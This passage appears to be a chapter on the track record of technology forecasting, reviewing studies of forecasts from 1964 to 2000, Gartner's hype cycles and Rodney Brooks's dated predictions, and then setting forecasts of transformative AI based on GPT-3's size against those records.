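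### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. The share was about 80% for computers and communication, and no more than about 50% in any of the eight other fields, which included defence, aerospace, biotechnology and lifestyle.

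Muehlhauser (2017), writing for Open Philanthropy, examined Albright's method. Eight experts independently rated each forecast as 1 (remarkable and came true), 2 (good and came true), 3 (might still happen), 4 (wrong) or 5 (absurd). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

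Averaging the ratings can fail a forecast that nearly all the judges think came true. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.13 and the forecast fails. Yet if five judges give it a 1 and three give it a 3, the average is 1.75 and it passes, although those three think it hasn't happened. The judges agreed most about clear forecasts, such as the one on satellite broadcasts, and least about ambiguous ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit".

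Albright attributes the good record in computing to trends already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, which let more people experiment with them and led to further improvements. However, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation seemed, so some of the successful forecasts may have been easy.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. It isn't quite clear that they expected that many to come true, but Muehlhauser found support for this reading in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83%. By their own estimates, each innovation on the main list should therefore have had a better than 83% chance, but fewer than half happened.

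### Success by method

A later study by Fye and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only two of nine forecast attributes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, though the researchers could not tell why from the data. They also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

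Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including NASA plans, United Nations projections and *The Year 2000*. Researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast counted as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, which is three years for a ten-year forecast. If a forecast gave a range of years, the event had to fall within that range.

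By this test, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Success varied with the method:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Two other categories together had only 15 forecasts. The difference in success rate between quantitative trend analysis and expert opinion is much too large to be due to chance, but the methods themselves may not be the cause. Almost all the quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, so a forecast's source mattered at least as much as its method.

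Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study. RAND asked its experts for breakthroughs they considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, according to *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by the US National Research Council. That differs from asking what will happen and when. About a quarter of the expert forecasts also looked more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed.

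Mullins's figures contradict Fye and colleagues on what experts do best. After Mullins removed 12 extreme cases, 52 of 78 quantitative trend forecasts had come true by the time of the study, whether on time or not, compared with 19 of 58 expert forecasts.

### Success by horizon

Mullins also found that a forecast's horizon made no difference to its accuracy, whereas Fye and colleagues had found that it did. Mullins's study left out forecasts of less than ten years, so it could not show whether short forecasts are more accurate than long ones. Its scoring rule also favoured the longest forecasts by allowing them larger errors.

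Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed, assuming that the event happens in some year of a 59-year period. A ten-year forecast can be three years early or late, so it has a window of seven years and a 7 in 59 chance, or 12%. A thirty-year forecast has a window of 19 years and a 32% chance. The last column of this table uses the same method:

| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Successful | Random guess |
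|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 33% | 13 to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | 23 to 38% |

The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while those for more than 20 years did little or no better than guessing. The comparison is rough, because forecasts that gave a range of years had their own windows. It still suggests that forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they are, as Fye and colleagues found.

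### How researchers score vague forecasts

Many forecasts are too vague to score as written. Mullins's team used a fixed dictionary to turn common phrases into something they could check:

| Wording | How the team scored it |
|---|---|
| "Soon", "near future" | Within 1 to 5 years |
| "Not too distant future" | Within 6 to 10 years |
| "Significant" growth | More than 15% |
| "Substantial" growth | More than 30% |
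| "Will", "likely", "probably" | The event will happen |
| "May", "could", "perhaps" | Not a forecast, so left out |
| "In the future" | Too vague, so left out |

The numbers are arbitrary, but they keep scorers from reinterpreting a phrase to fit the outcome. Under these rules, OpenAI's 2019 statement that language models "could have significant societal impacts" would not count as a forecast. Nor would Altman's remark that AI would change the world, because it has no date.

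The dictionary also treats a forecast with a probability of 60% or more as a claim that the event will happen. Someone who gives ten events a 60% chance each should expect about four of them not to happen, but this method would count those four as errors.

Knowing what a forecast's words mean is not always enough to tell what it predicted. The 1964 RAND study predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser points out that this could mean one universal vaccine, a vaccine against several diseases, or wide use of separate vaccines. The study also predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. Taken literally, this had already come true, because the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed that they had misunderstood such forecasts.

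About 41% of all the forecasts the researchers checked needed at least moderate interpretation. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which had the 68% success rate, needed the most. The researchers had to interpret every forecast in it to some extent, and 79% of them to a moderate extent. Generous readings may therefore partly explain the best result for quantitative trend analysis.

The size of the allowed error matters even more, and a success rate means little unless that size is stated. In 1972, for example, forecasters predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but it reached that level around 2005. The forecast fails if the year has to be exact but passes under the 30% rule, which here allows an error of about eight years. A random guess succeeds 1.6% of the time if the year must be exact, 21% under the 30% rule, and 60% if the error can be as long as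 the forecast itself.

The forecasts that nobody could check add further uncertainty. The success rate for all 761 forecasts would be 20% if all of these failed and 63% if they all came true.

### Were the forecasts better than guessing?

The statistical test does not support Mullins's conclusion that every method did better than an uninformed guess. It shows only whether a method did clearly worse than guessing, but Mullins treats any method that did not as having done better. Excluding the extreme cases, expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for a guess. Mullins still counts expert opinion as better than guessing because chance could explain the gap.

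An appendix repeats the test with the extreme cases included and one fewer expert success. In that version, the expert forecasts do significantly worse than guessing, so a handful of cases can reverse the conclusion. The 21% figure is also too low, because it averages over horizons of 1 to 36 years and the study had no forecasts shorter than ten years. Averaging over 10 to 36 years raises it to 25%.

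Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, found its comparison with guessing unconvincing. He also concluded that past forecasting exercises are of little use for learning about long-range forecasting. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and usually nobody planned to check their answers, so they had little incentive to be accurate. No one had randomly assigned methods to forecasters, which would have separated the effect of a method from the difficulty of the questions. Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on expert judgement avoids most of these problems. But in the results Tetlock published in 2005, "long-term" mostly meant three to five years.

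Fye and colleagues report that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, and so does Mullins. This seems to contradict the common view that forecasters are too optimistic. But Mullins could measure an error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. The comparison therefore leaves out the clearest cases of excessive optimism, such as an event predicted for 1990 that still hasn't happened.

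### Gartner's hype cycles

Albright and Mullins scored forecasts from books and planning documents written to survey the future, not predictions made to promote a new product at launch. Gartner, a research firm, has published a chart called the hype cycle since 1995. It is closer to a sample of launch predictions because it covers technologies that are attracting attention at the time.

Gartner places each technology on a curve of expectations, which rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and recover as people find practical uses. Gartner tells clients that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time", so each placement is a kind of forecast. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) identifies two theories behind the curve, one about how expectations inflate and the other about how technologies improve along an S-shaped path.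 Inflated expectations and improvement need not occur together, since people can get excited about a technology that never improves enough to be useful.

Michael Mullany of the investment firm Icon Ventures reviewed 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* says Gartner's predictions held up "Not that well". The start of his article, which appears in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), gives examples from the first chart. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it, while "emergent computing" disappeared. Speech recognition seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

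The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage do not recover. Cloud computing and social media spread without a comparable slump.

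These figures give rough limits for a base rate. If a fifth of all technologies complete the cycle, and four in ten of those in the trough recover, then about half of all technologies fall into the trough (0.2 / 0.4), and about 30% of the total stay there. An unknown share of the other half comes into wide use, so the overall share that does is between 20% and 70%. This range applies only to technologies prominent enough for Gartner to track, and wide use is a much smaller change than an industrial revolution.

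Even a sensible base rate can mislead about a particular case. In 2024, The Economist reported that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, and suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. Two years later, nearly half of American workers were using AI at work. A share of companies can't be compared directly with a share of workers, but AI had clearly not faded away.

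### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one of the most careful public records of technology predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Some were responses to promises by the head of SpaceX. In most of the predictions, he said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

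In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. He thinks many readers considered them very pessimistic at the time. Some took offence, for example, at his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, according to his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

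This record supports the view that new technologies spread more slowly than their promoters expect, at least in the fields Brooks knows. But a "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right, because it can fail only if the event happens too soon and is correct even if the event never happens. Brooks took a greater risk when he also named a latest date. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, and they did not.

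Brooks also has to decide what counts as driverless. He predicted that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major American city before 2032. Waymo, Google's taxi company, already seems to offer one, but Brooks doesn't count it because people in remote centres can give the cars instructions when they get stuck. Passengers might count it, since nobody is in the driver's seat.

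Brooks's best-known success is open to a similar question. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he says he had no idea it would be them. But language models are deep neural networks, so a strict judge could mark the prediction wrong.

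### Overestimates and underestimates

According to The Economist, futurologists in the 1990s predicted that everyone would do all their shopping online within a couple of years. The stock market crashed in 2000, and 135 big internet companies failed. Online shopping became an enormous business, but much more slowly than the forecasters had predicted, and people still buy most goods in shops.

Space tourism fell further short of Brooks's forecast of frequent flights by 2026, which he had tried to make realistic. By mid-2026, the only two companies in the business, Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin, had each flown fewer than 100 people. Virgin Galactic had not flown since June 2024, and Blue Origin had paused its programme for two years to work on landing people on the Moon. Brooks had not expected competition for a government contract to interrupt the flights.

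People have also underestimated new technologies. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of technology, agrees that forecasts are generally too optimistic but names railways, cars, computers and mobile telephones as exceptions. Ken Olsen, who led the computer maker DEC, doubted that people needed computers at home, but most American households now have one.

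Brooks made no specific prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, but he writes that he did not foresee anything like the growth in its flights. It flew 46 times in the eight years before he made his predictions and 536 times in the next eight, which is growth of about 38% a year. He was sceptical of several of SpaceX's more ambitious plans, and those have so far progressed even more slowly than he expected.

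A technology can also succeed beyond expectations without having the effects people predicted. Odlyzko describes how both supporters and opponents of the railways expected trains to replace horses. Instead, Britain's horse population kept growing until 1905, because people and goods had to get to the stations.

Cases like these show the kinds of mistake people make, but not how often they make them. Suppose 1,000 products each launch with a bold prediction, and 20 of the predictions come true. A writer who chooses the ten most famous successes and the ten most famous failures will have a list on which half the predictions came true, when the real share is 2%. A longer list of famous cases has the same problem. Finding the real share would require listing all the launches in some period before knowing how they turned out, then checking every prediction.

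### Model size compared with the better forecasts

A prediction based on GPT-3's size resembles the forecasts that did well in that it concerns computing, the field with the best record in Albright's study, and starts from a number that had been growing rapidly. But the trends that Albright credits had lasted for years and had lowered costs as well as increased capability. At the rate Cotra assumed, the price of computing fell by a factor of only about 1.4 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so OpenAI had to get most of the increase in training compute by spending more.

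The National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change. Growth in model size, for example, was bound to slow because budgets could not keep rising at that pace. Forecasters can also extrapolate a long-running trend too boldly. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed to two centuries of rising life expectancy and predicted that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year, but it has never come close to that pace.

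Forecasting transformative AI from model size also differs from most quantitative trend analysis, which predicts future values of the same quantity it measures. The United Nations, for example, used past population figures to forecast later ones. Going from parameters to transformative AI takes three links. The first is quantitative, but the last relies on expert opinion, which had the lowest success rate of the five main methods in Mullins's study.

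Predicting transformative AI also requires an economic forecast, because it is measured by the growth of world output. Only 18% of the economic forecasts that Mullins checked succeeded, the lowest share of any field, compared with 37% of the technology forecasts. More than half of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, which may account for some of the difference.

Most predictions made at GPT-3's launch also lacked a short horizon and a defined outcome. Mullins's team would have left such claims out of the study, so the success rates above don't apply to them.

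The LessWrong user's correct guess about GPT-3's parameter count is the closest match to Albright's successful forecasts. It predicted model size itself by extending a trend in computing about a year ahead, and anyone could check the number once OpenAI published it.
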